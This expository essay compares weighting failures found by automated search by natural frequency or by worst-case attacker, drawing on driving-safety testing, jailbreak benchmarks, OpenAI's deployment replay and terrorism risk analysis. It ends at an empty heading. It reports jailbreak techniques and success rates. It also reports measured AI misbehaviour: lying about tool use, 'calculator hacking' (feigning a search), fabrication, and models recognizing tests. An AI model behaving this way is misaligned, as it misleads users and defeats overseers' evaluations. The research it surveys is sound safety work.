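# Weighting AI failures found by search: natural frequency or worst-case attacker

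## Why a failure found by search needs a weight

Failure search methods test a system automatically, using a program to look for inputs that make the system fail. Self-driving car engineers use them to find traffic situations that end in a collision. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use them to find prompts that make the model give dangerous help. A search can find hundreds of failures in a few hours. Some matter far more than others, so anyone reading the results needs a weight for each failure, a number that expresses how much it matters.

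Driving safety researchers usually weight a failure by how often the conditions for it arise in traffic. Researchers who test language models against deliberate misuse usually assume that somebody will look for the failure, in which case its rarity in ordinary use may not protect anyone. These approaches can rank the same two failures in opposite orders.

### How the searches work

Driving searches mostly run in simulation. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software Autoware Mini on a scene in which a pedestrian crosses a straight road in front of the car. Versions of the scene differ in the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. Their search program starts with 20 versions spread evenly over the permitted ranges, simulates each one, and scores how dangerous it was, using measures such as the smallest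 gap between car and pedestrian. It then creates new versions by combining the numbers from pairs of the most dangerous ones and changing the results slightly, and repeats the cycle for three hours. A fixed rule marks a test as a failure if the car comes too close to the pedestrian while still moving, and the program returns all the failures at the end. An average run contained about 410 tests and 247 failures.

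*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the automated testing of language models, often called automated red teaming, as a search problem. The goal is to find a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to give help its safeguards should refuse. In a simple search, one language model writes requests, the model under test answers them, and a judge (a person or another program) marks the answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had one model write requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured how likely other models were to answer with telltale details such as the name of a key ingredient. More aggressive searches keep the wording that came closest to working and vary it.

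### A list without frequencies

Either search produces a list of inputs on which the system failed. Each entry proves that a failure exists. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes much red teaming as an "existence proof" of this kind, with no attempt to quantify. The list does not show how often the failures would happen in use, because the program chose the inputs for their danger.

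A comparison by Sorokin and colleagues shows this. When they searched the pedestrian scene with one detailed simulator, about a fifth of the tests failed. With their new method, which sends some tests to a faster and cruder simulator, three fifths failed. The driving software was the same both times, so the difference came from the search. Every test also included a pedestrian stepping into the road, which doesn't happen in most minutes of driving. The failures a search finds may also be near-copies of one another. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that searches for individual failures tend to converge on a single one. Finding no failures doesn't prove a system is safe either, as *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out for control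 systems at sea.

Language-model testers do publish a figure that looks like a frequency, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests on which an attack gets the model to comply. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, put 264 harmful requests to eight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Neither percentage measures how often users get unsafe replies, because the team selected the requests from a pool of about 12,000. They kept only those that got an unsafe reply from at least two of twelve trial models, and favoured those that most of the twelve handled safely. Checked against human labels, their automated judge also flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe, and they warn against treating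 the rates as precise.

The number of attempts also changes the figure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time. Someone who sends it 392 times and counts any success has a 98% chance of recording one, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² is about 0.98. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes more generally that a measured harm rate depends on the whole set-up, including the attack method and the scoring rule, and can change while the model stays the same. She also compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

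There is direct evidence that hard test prompts are a poor guide to how often failures occur in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to predict whether various kinds of disallowed output would become more or less common with a new model. For kinds whose rate then changed by a factor of at least 1.5, prompts selected because they had caused trouble before predicted the right direction 54% of the time, little better than chance. Replaying a representative sample of real conversations through the new model predicted it 92% of the time. These results don't show how well the selected prompts reveal what an attacker could do.

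### The natural failure probability

Attaching a frequency to a failure requires some notation. Let x stand for an input: a whole traffic scene for a car, or a whole conversation for an assistant. The natural distribution, p(x), gives the probability that x occurs in ordinary use. The failure set, F, contains every input on which the system fails. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, define a car's crash rate as the probability that a scene from natural traffic falls in F:

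P(F) = Σ p(x), summed over every x in F.

This is the natural failure probability. Each failure on the list is weighted by the total p(x) of the inputs that trigger it. A language model can refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next, so each p(x) should be multiplied by the probability that the prompt produces the failure. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a fixed query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability.

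Weighting failures by frequency alone counts a scraped bumper the same as a death. Severity, written h(x) here, is the damage a failure does when it happens. Multiplying each p(x) by h(x) and adding up the results gives the expected harm per use, and multiplying that sum by the number of uses per year gives the expected harm per year. Safety engineers also use the term exposure for how often, or for how long, a system is in a situation where a given failure can happen. A failure's frequency is its exposure times the chance that the system fails in that situation. A car that stays on motorways has almost no exposure to crossing pedestrians, so a braking fault that appears only at crossings adds little to its P(F), however reliably the fault appears there.

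P(F) can be estimated by drawing scenes from p and counting the crashes, but crashes are so rare that Yang and colleagues put the distance needed at hundreds of millions of miles, sometimes billions. Testers therefore draw scenes from a more dangerous distribution, q, and multiply each crash by p(x)/q(x). If a scene is a thousand times more common in the test than in traffic, a crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash. This correction needs both probabilities, which a bare list of failures from an evolutionary search doesn't include.

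*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification means finding any x in F, most-likely-failure analysis means finding the x in F with the highest p(x), and failure probability estimation means computing P(F). A tester who succeeds at falsification alone learns only that P(F) is probably not zero.

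### The worst case

The other weight starts from a threat model, a statement of who attacks, with what knowledge, resources, access and goal. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues the attacker can send one text prompt and read the reply, with no view of the model's internals and no second turn. A threat model of this sort marks out a set of inputs that the attacker can reach, written R here. The worst case is the largest damage available within it:

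W = max h(x), taken over every x that lies in both F and R.

W does not depend on the natural distribution of inputs. An input that ordinary users would practically never type counts in full if the attacker can construct it, and only the threat model determines which inputs are excluded. A threat model that allows the attacker more can raise W but never lower it. Allowing a long conversation, for instance, enlarges R but does not change P(F). Because W is a maximum and not a sum, a failure gets the same weight whether it happens once or a thousand times.

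### Hazard, attack and risk

Maple and colleagues distinguish between hazards, attacks and risk, which discussions of jailbreaks often conflate. A hazard is a potential source or category of harm, such as violent crime or self-harm. An attack is the mechanism that induces the hazardous behaviour, such as role-play or writing the request in code. Risk combines the likelihood of a hazardous outcome with the severity of its consequences.

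Hazards and attacks vary independently in the benchmark, so its results show how much an attack changes the failure rate for a given hazard. Requests about violent crime drew an unsafe reply 1.56% of the time in plain form and 16.67% of the time under attack. Across all hazards, attacks based on role-play and templates succeeded 35.7% of the time, while those that hid the request in an encoding or slightly changed its wording succeeded less than 15% of the time.

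These figures don't measure risk, because they leave out how likely anyone is to send such a prompt and count a violating reply about sexual content as much as one about weapons of mass destruction. The team did consider severity when deciding what to publish, a decision nobody could reverse. It used worst-case weighting, explicitly judging each piece of benchmark material by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical expected harm, and it scrutinized weapons material especially closely.

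### Two failures, two rankings

The weights can differ greatly. Suppose an assistant holds a billion conversations a year and a search has found two failures. Failure A occurs by chance once in a million conversations and does 1 unit of harm each time. Failure B occurs by chance once in 10¹⁵ conversations and does 10,000 units of harm each time.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per conversation | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
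| Expected occurrences a year | 1,000 | 0.000001 |
| Harm per occurrence | 1 unit | 10,000 units |
| Expected harm a year, by natural frequency | 1,000 units | 0.01 units |
| Worst-case weight | 1 unit | 10,000 units |

Weighting by natural frequency makes A a hundred thousand times as important as B, which would occur by accident about once in a million years. Weighting by worst case makes B ten thousand times as important as A, provided an attacker can reach both. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about how the input reaches the assistant. Neither accounts for how hard it would be for someone to cause B.

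The example also shows why failure search makes the question pressing. Anyone who sampled a million ordinary conversations would expect to see A once and would have a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing B. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their own method would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations if they simulated only 1 million. Failures like B are found mainly because someone searched for them, so a list produced by search can be full of failures whose natural frequency is close to zero.

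### Who selects the input

The two rankings differ in what they assume about who, if anyone, selects x. In an accident, nobody picks the input because it causes failure. It comes from weather, traffic and people going about their business, and p(x) describes how often it occurs. In misuse, a person picks the input because it lies in F. The natural distribution then gives only how often honest users would encounter the failure by chance, which may have no bearing on how often an attacker will trigger it. Some cases combine the two, as when a stranger plants text on a web page and an ordinary user's assistant later happens to read it.

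The vocabulary of the driving literature can obscure this. Corso and colleagues use "adversary" for the software that chooses disturbances during the search, which does not imply that anyone on the road wants a crash. The type of system also doesn't determine whether a failure is accidental or deliberate. A pedestrian may step out by mistake or jump out to make the car brake, and Kaur notes that the traffic reaching a deployed language model mixes ordinary use, requests that resemble misuse, and deliberate attacks. The same failure on a list can therefore result from either an accident or an attack. Which weight fits each case, and what should replace p(x) when someone chooses x on purpose?

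## The case for weighting failures by how often they occur

The strongest argument for natural frequency comes from road traffic, where most people are not trying to cause a crash. A pedestrian who steps out without looking, or a driver who brakes late, does so for reasons unrelated to the software in the approaching car, so the natural distribution p(x) describes how often the car will meet them. The total harm from a failure depends on how often it happens and how bad it is, so anyone who wants fewer deaths and injuries should work on the failures that cause most of them.

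The worst case gives engineers of self-driving cars little guidance, because no car can avoid every conceivable crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. A search that can steer the other car freely will nearly always find such a collision, whatever software it is testing. Every car therefore has much the same worst case, and W cannot separate a careful driving program from a reckless one. W also does not fall when engineers repair a common fault, because the head-on crash is still possible. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) concludes that testers should look for the most likely failures rather than just any failure.

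Engineers also have limited time. Repairing a fault that injures someone 40 times a year prevents 2,000 times as many injuries as repairing one that would cause the same injury once in 50 years. If both repairs take the same time, an engineer who starts with the rare fault lets more people get hurt. Rare failures still count under this weighting, since a rare crash that kills fifty people can add more to expected harm than a common one that dents a door.

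### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing, described by Lee and colleagues, builds this preference into the search. It treats the test scenario as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. At each step, a decision-maker picks an action and collects a reward, and the current state and the action determine what can happen next.

In a driving test, the state, s, is the whole simulated scene, including the positions and speeds of the car and everyone near it. The search program is the decision-maker, and its actions are disturbances, x. A disturbance is anything in the surroundings that the simulator would normally draw at random, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's change of pace or an error in a sensor reading. The search program chooses the disturbance instead, and the simulator returns p(x | s), the probability that it would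 have occurred by chance in that state. The driving software reacts as usual, and the search program needs no access to the software's internal workings.

The program looks for the sequence of disturbances that maximizes

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

on the condition that the last state lies in the failure set F. The reward steers it there. While the scene is running, each disturbance earns the logarithm of its probability, which is zero for a certain event and a large negative number for an improbable one. If the scene ends in a failure, the program earns a fixed bonus. If it ends without one, the program pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, for instance the gap that remained between car and pedestrian, so a near miss scores better than a clear one.

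The rewards use logarithms because the program maximizes a sum, while the probability of a path is a product. A path of three disturbances with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 has a probability of 0.001. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities, −0.693, −2.303 and −3.912, add up to −6.908, which is the logarithm of 0.001. Among paths that end in failure, the one with the highest total is therefore the most probable.

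The program improves through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error over many simulated runs. Testers make the gap between bonus and penalty large enough that the program first finds some failure and then searches for more probable versions of it. For example, it might first find a crash that requires a wildly erratic pedestrian, then one that requires only a slightly careless pedestrian. All failures earn the same bonus, so the method doesn't account for severity unless the tester restricts F to serious crashes.

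Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. They gave the development team the most likely sequences of events leading to a near mid-air collision. They also built a version that compares two systems and looks for likely events in which the new system fails and the old one doesn't. This helps with the swerving car, because the results exclude crashes that neither system avoids.

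### The pedestrian crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, brought the method from aircraft to cars. Their simulated car approached a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty two-lane road. Its deliberately simple driving program treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead, so the car would stop at the crossing, and ignored anyone still on the pavement.

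The search program controlled how each pedestrian accelerated and how much error the car's sensors added to the pedestrian's position and speed. The team tried three starting arrangements, and in each of them the search found a collision:

| Starting arrangement | Score of the most likely crash found | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 metres from the middle of the near lane | −62 | Pedestrian |
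| One pedestrian, 4 metres from the middle of the near lane | −1.7 | Car |
| Two pedestrians, one on each side | −52 | Pedestrian |

A score nearer zero means a more likely crash. The pedestrian who started 4 metres away would be hit just by continuing to walk, so the search barely had to interfere. With a single pedestrian 2 metres away, the search had to turn the pedestrian towards the car. In this case, the most likely crash was also the one most worth fixing, because it exposed a real defect in the car, which did not look for people approaching the crossing. Koren and colleagues suggest extending the car's view beyond the kerb.

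The scores in the table come from a neural network that learned to choose the disturbances. An older method, which searches a tree of possible choices, found crashes that were less likely in all three arrangements. When the lone pedestrian was 2 metres away, it also needed about 600 times as many simulator steps, counting the hundred repeat runs the team thought necessary to be confident in its result.

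None of the scores converts into crashes per mile. The team replaced the log-probability in the reward with a formula based on how far each disturbance lay from the average one. Their model pedestrian holds a steady course on average and deviates from it by amounts they chose by hand, and they left a more realistic model to later work. The experiment showed that the search could find likely crashes under its assumptions. Estimating how often crashes happen on real roads would also require real-world probabilities, for instance from simulated traffic calibrated to crash statistics.

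### One likely path or many unlikely ones

Even when the probabilities are exact, the probability of the most likely failure is a poor substitute for the total probability of failure. Suppose a car can crash along one path with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per journey, and along 10,000 other paths with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each. Adaptive stress testing would return the first path, because it is a thousand times more likely than any other. But the other paths have a combined probability of 10⁻⁵, so they would cause ten times as many crashes. Repairing only the first path would prevent about 9% of all crashes.

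The numbers are plausible because pedestrians can vary their speed and direction in countless small ways, and one defect can make the car fail on many similar paths. When speeds and distances vary continuously, p becomes a density. Any exact path then has a probability of zero, and only a range of paths can have a nonzero frequency.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer aim at the whole family. They define a distribution over failures,

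f(τ) = p(τ) / P(F) for every path τ that ends in failure, and zero for every other path.

A program that draws paths from f produces only crashes, and it produces each kind in the same proportion as traffic would. If a missed turn signal causes 30% of crashes in traffic, it causes about 30% of the crashes the program draws.

To draw from f, they calculate v(s), the probability that a scene now in state s will end in a crash. It equals 1 if a crash has happened and 0 if the scene has ended safely. For any earlier state,

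v(s) = Σ p(x | s) · v(s′), summed over every disturbance x, where s′ is the state that x leads to.

The program can therefore work backwards from the crashes. Suppose an approaching driver holds a steady speed 99% of the time, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, and speeds up 1% of the time, with a 1 in 20 chance. Then v is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0006. Speeding up contributes 0.0005 of that, so the program should make the driver speed up in about 83% of the crashes it draws.

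The calculation becomes unmanageable as traffic gets heavier. The team gave each vehicle 900 possible states, so two vehicles have 810,000 combined states and five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. They solved the problem for the test car paired with each other vehicle, then trained a neural network to combine the answers. In scenes with two and five vehicles, they found more failures than the methods they compared it with. They too had to invent the disturbance probabilities. For example, they gave another driver a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching a turn signal on or off in each 0.18-second step. They recommend using real driving data instead.

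*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the failure probability directly, because a tester who does this well also finds individual failures in the process and can identify the most likely one. Failures that a search has already found can also contribute to this estimate if each is weighted by p(x)/q(x), a method known as importance sampling.

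### Crashes the car could not have avoided

Another weakness of adaptive stress testing is that it counts failures that are the pedestrian's fault. In the crossing experiment, the pedestrian was to blame in two of the three arrangements, and Koren and colleagues admit that those crashes gave the car's designer no idea what to improve. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found the same problem in a more complicated scene with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures they asked for, the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to the car.

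This happens because both teams define the set of failures, F, as every collision, or every approach closer than a set distance. A search for the most likely member of F therefore does not favor crashes that better software would have prevented. The problem may grow as cars improve, because each repair removes avoidable crashes from F, and other people's mistakes cause a larger share of those that remain.

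Koren and colleagues proposed narrowing F to the collisions for which the car was responsible. Corso, Du and colleagues did this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that includes minimum safe distances. If reaction time is zero, as they assumed, the safe distance behind something moving in the same direction is

d = v₁²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂), or zero if that is negative,

where v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ is the speed of whatever is in front, and b₁ and b₂ are their braking rates. With the team's figures, a car travelling at 11 metres per second needs about 9 metres to stop behind a stationary object. Once a situation becomes dangerous, the rules say how each party must respond, for example by braking at a certain rate. The search then counts a crash as a failure only if the car broke the rules in more than a chosen share of the time steps.

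With one pedestrian and the original reward, the car was not at fault in most of the crashes. With the changed reward, it had broken the rules at some point in every crash, and for more than a quarter of the time in most of them. In one example, sensor errors made the car drive straight at a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

As a separate remedy, the team also tried adding a bonus for crashes that differ from those already found, using the scene with two cars. In 4 of the 25 results, a car then caused the danger to a pedestrian, and in 6 the cars came too close to each other. Pedestrians still caused the other 15.

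Narrowing F fits the case for natural frequency, because the weight is meant to direct repairs and no repair prevents an unavoidable crash. But drivers can avoid some crashes that would not be their fault. A cautious driver slows down near a school even when the rules don't require it, and so avoids some crashes that a child would have caused. If a test counts only crashes that are the car's fault, this kind of caution doesn't improve the car's score. Anyone estimating total harm should count every crash and then estimate how much of the harm each repair would remove.

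### Exposure in the car industry's standards

Car makers also use frequency in ISO 26262, the industry's main safety standard for faults in electronics and software. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each one for severity, exposure and controllability in each relevant driving situation. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (drivers can generally control the hazard) to C3 (drivers can hardly control it, or can't at all).

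A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. Leaving aside the zero classes, the level depends on the sum of the ratings. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labeled QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality control is enough. A potentially fatal hazard that drivers can't control is therefore rated D if the situation is common (3 + 4 + 3) and only A if it is very rare (3 + 1 + 3). Exposure again refers to how common the driving situation is, not how often the component breaks.

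*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a report for the US road safety regulator, gives the example of a driver who leaves a motorway on a sharply curved exit with adaptive cruise control still on. The radar may fail to detect the vehicle ahead in time, and the car may run into the back of it. The severity is S3, but the exposure is only E2, and the standard's examples put controllability at C0 or C1. These ratings give QM, which means the standard doesn't treat this potentially fatal hazard as a safety matter in that situation. The hazard's final level could be higher, because the standard requires engineers to use the worst rating across all the situations they examine.

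In the assessment, Van Eikema Hommes questions whether the low ratings should have so much influence. New systems have no record, so experts often estimate exposure by judgement, and people judge rare events badly. It is also unclear what evidence shows that drivers could control the car on that exit. Van Eikema Hommes writes that the most conservative course is to set the probability at 100% where no valid statistics exist, which leaves severity as the only measure. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, already rates software by severity alone, on the grounds that software errors don't occur at random as hardware failures do. Some safety engineers therefore ignore frequency even when there is no attacker, because they can't measure it.

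Many failures that a search finds fall outside ISO 26262 because nothing in the car has malfunctioned. A camera working as designed may fail to detect a lane marking in low sun, or the software may misjudge a turning lorry. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these cases as "safety of the intended functionality". In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied an early version of the standard to a motorway driving system. They listed what are now called triggering conditions, the circumstances that could set off dangerous behaviour, for the camera, the radar, the maps and each main algorithm. They also listed conditions involving the driver, who may misread a warning or react wrongly to it.

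The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. A successful search moves a scenario from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe. Engineers can then restrict where the system operates, improve the design or judge the remaining risk. Becker and colleagues discuss judging that risk by comparison with crash statistics and human drivers.

Triggering conditions also make it easier to weight failures by frequency. A search returns a single scene, with a pedestrian walking at a particular speed and the sun at a particular angle, and that scene will practically never recur. A triggering condition such as "low sun ahead of a faded lane marking" covers a class of scenes, and engineers can estimate how common that class is. If the condition occurs on one journey in 1,000 and the car leaves its lane in one out of 100 such cases, the failure has a natural frequency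 of one in 100,000 journeys.

### Replaying real conversations

A company that runs a chatbot has a direct record of the chatbot's natural distribution in its users' conversations. OpenAI uses this record in Deployment Simulation, a method it announced in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams and colleagues describe the method in detail in the accompanying paper.

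The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another language model checks the replies against fixed descriptions of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The share of replies with a given problem is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is public, the team runs the same checks on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

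The project analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, but did not use all of them to make its forecasts. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and were used mainly to check those forecasts. The rest were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, about 200,000 each.

OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. According to the paper, the team filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed a revised set, which the published results use, on 20 April, after the release but a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. Filing the forecasts before looking still protects against adjusting them to fit the outcomes, but OpenAI did not have the revised forecasts when it decided to release the model.

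Seven of the 20 categories, including the most and least accurate forecasts, came out as follows, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
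| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all the releases, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation software and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

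Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and prompts that had caused trouble before did so in 7 (54%). That is a small sample, and three of the prompts' six misses involved extremism, where they drew no unsafe replies from any of the models and so predicted no change. Replay still leads without those three cases, but by less, with 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. Its lead is also smaller over all 27 cases, including small changes, at 20 against 16.

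Replay showed no overall advantage over simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, which takes less work. Replay gave the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories and the worse one in 9 (p = 0.66). It did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasting more accurately in 8 of those 11 categories. Replay is also useful when a failure is new and has no previous rate to go on. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the team later simulated that release, their automated audit found it.

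Replay has a further advantage over artificial tests because models often recognize those as tests and may behave differently. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled as evaluations 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

These results show that developers with a chatbot's logs can measure the natural frequency of its common failures. Outsiders lack those logs, though the team obtained weaker forecasts from public chat data. Expected harm also depends on how severe each failure is. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, but comparing the harm from each requires a judgment about how much worse one case of extremist content is.

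### What a replay cannot contain

OpenAI writes that in these experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would appear once on average in a replay of 200,000 messages, and not at all about 37% of the time. Failure A, the common one in the earlier example, happened once in a million conversations, so a replay of that size would probably miss it. On a service that handles a billion messages a year, a failure just below the limit would happen almost 5,000 times a year.

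Kinds of failure that nobody has named yet are even harder to detect. For its search of GPT-5.4's real traffic, the team calculated that it could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies, assuming the automated audit notices anything that appears at least ten times.

A bigger sample lowers the limit, but slowly. To see ten cases of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer would have to replay about 100 million. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations and then correcting for the choice, much as driving researchers do with importance sampling. Other researchers forecast rare failures from the pattern of more common ones. Neither approach helps if the danger comes from an ability that the old model lacked and that none of the old conversations would elicit.

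Deliberate misuse is a bigger gap in the logs. They contain some attackers, and a replay counts them in proportion to how active they were. But someone planning a crime has good reason to be in one of the groups the sample leaves out: business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who decline to share their data, and programmers who connect to the model directly.

The attackers in the logs also can't respond to the new model, because their messages are fixed and they worked out the wording against the previous model. If the new model refuses, a real attacker would rephrase and try again, but the replay ends after one reply. In early trials, the team found that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but these were estimates of average rates across all users, which a few persistent attackers would hardly affect.

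Finally, a new model can attract new attackers. If it is the first that can give real help with a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network, people who had no use for the old model will start using it for that purpose. Conversations recorded before the release don't include their requests. OpenAI acknowledges that past traffic may not match how people use a more capable model, and it still relies on adversarial testing for rare, severe risks.

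## The case for assuming that an attacker will find the failure

Security engineers start with an attacker who looks for the failure on purpose, which a replay of old conversations leaves out. Failure B in the earlier example would almost never occur by accident, but an attacker who knows the input can trigger it at any time.

Attackers can also use each refusal as a clue to what the safeguards react to, and word the next attempt accordingly. Natural hazards, such as bad weather for a car, don't adapt like this. An attacker who succeeds can repeat the input, automate it, or post it online for thousands of people to copy. A failure that nobody has seen in five years may therefore happen ten thousand times in the sixth, with nothing in the earlier record to predict it.

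### Random faults and hostile opponents

Computer security researchers drew this distinction decades ago. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham discussed cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions. Researchers routinely found errors in well-known protocols, sometimes years after publication, even though a protocol may consist of only two to five messages. Anderson and Needham attributed the difficulty to an opponent who can alter messages at will. Designing for such an opponent, they wrote, is like programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

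In his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2001), the security engineer Bruce Schneier contrasts a computer facing an intelligent adversary with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only random errors and mistakes. He notes that engineers have designed many programs to withstand Murphy, but that withstanding an adversary is a different task.

Checksums show that a failure can be rare by chance and still be easy for an attacker to cause. The sender of a message calculates a short number from its contents and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the numbers match. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly garbled message passes about once in 4 billion times. An attacker who rewrites the message can calculate a new checksum to go with it and pass every time, so the one-in-4-billion figure applies only to random errors.

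### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The fullest debate about whether to weight deliberate attacks by their probability comes from research on terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government needed a way to decide which targets to protect, and the Department of Homeland Security adopted methods based on a formula:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the damage a successful attack causes. The product of the three is the expected harm from one kind of attack.

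The formula works well for floods. Threat is the probability that a river reaches a certain flow in a given year, vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and consequence is the loss of life and property. Engineers can estimate all three from river records, physical models and past damage. In the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), a committee judged the department's models of natural hazards to be near the state of the art. But it concluded that multiplying the three factors was not an adequate way to calculate terrorism risk, because the factors affect one another. A stronger fence at one site lowers that site's vulnerability, which may also make an attack there less likely and an attack somewhere else more likely. The committee cites Golany and colleagues (2009), who found that the best way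 to divide a defence budget can differ between chance events and deliberate adversaries.

The department's approach descends from studies of nuclear reactor accidents. The committee quotes a warning that Rasmussen gave in 1976 about one of the first of these studies, which had assumed that failures are basically random. For deliberate human acts, he wrote, "such an assumption is surely not valid".

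Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticized the formula for ignoring correlations between its factors. Suppose a site is unguarded on half of all nights, and an attacker chooses exactly those nights. An analyst who multiplies the chance of an attack (0.5) by the chance that the site is unguarded (0.5) gets 0.25. The true chance of a successful attack on a given night is 0.5, because every attack comes on an unguarded night. Cox also objected that the formula's scores don't show how to divide a budget between targets. He recommended models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly.

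### Estimates that change what they estimate

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that an estimate of an attack's probability can become wrong because the attacker learns of it. Suppose a defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the two attacks that the experts ranked most likely now have a probability of zero, however careful the experts were.

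An estimate can also cause the attack it predicts. If another attacker doesn't know which attack would work and copies the one the defender's experts rank as most likely to succeed, the top-ranked attack will always happen. The experts' prediction would be just as accurate if they had ranked the attacks at random.

The experts might produce identical rankings in both cases. The cases differ in the attacker's decision rule, which the formula leaves out. Vulnerability, the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, also depends on this rule. An attacker who waits for a 90% chance of success will succeed more often than one who settles for 30%, so nobody can state that probability without knowing how patient the attacker is. Floods don't pose this problem, because a river has no decision rule and a forecast doesn't change the rainfall.

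### The two targets

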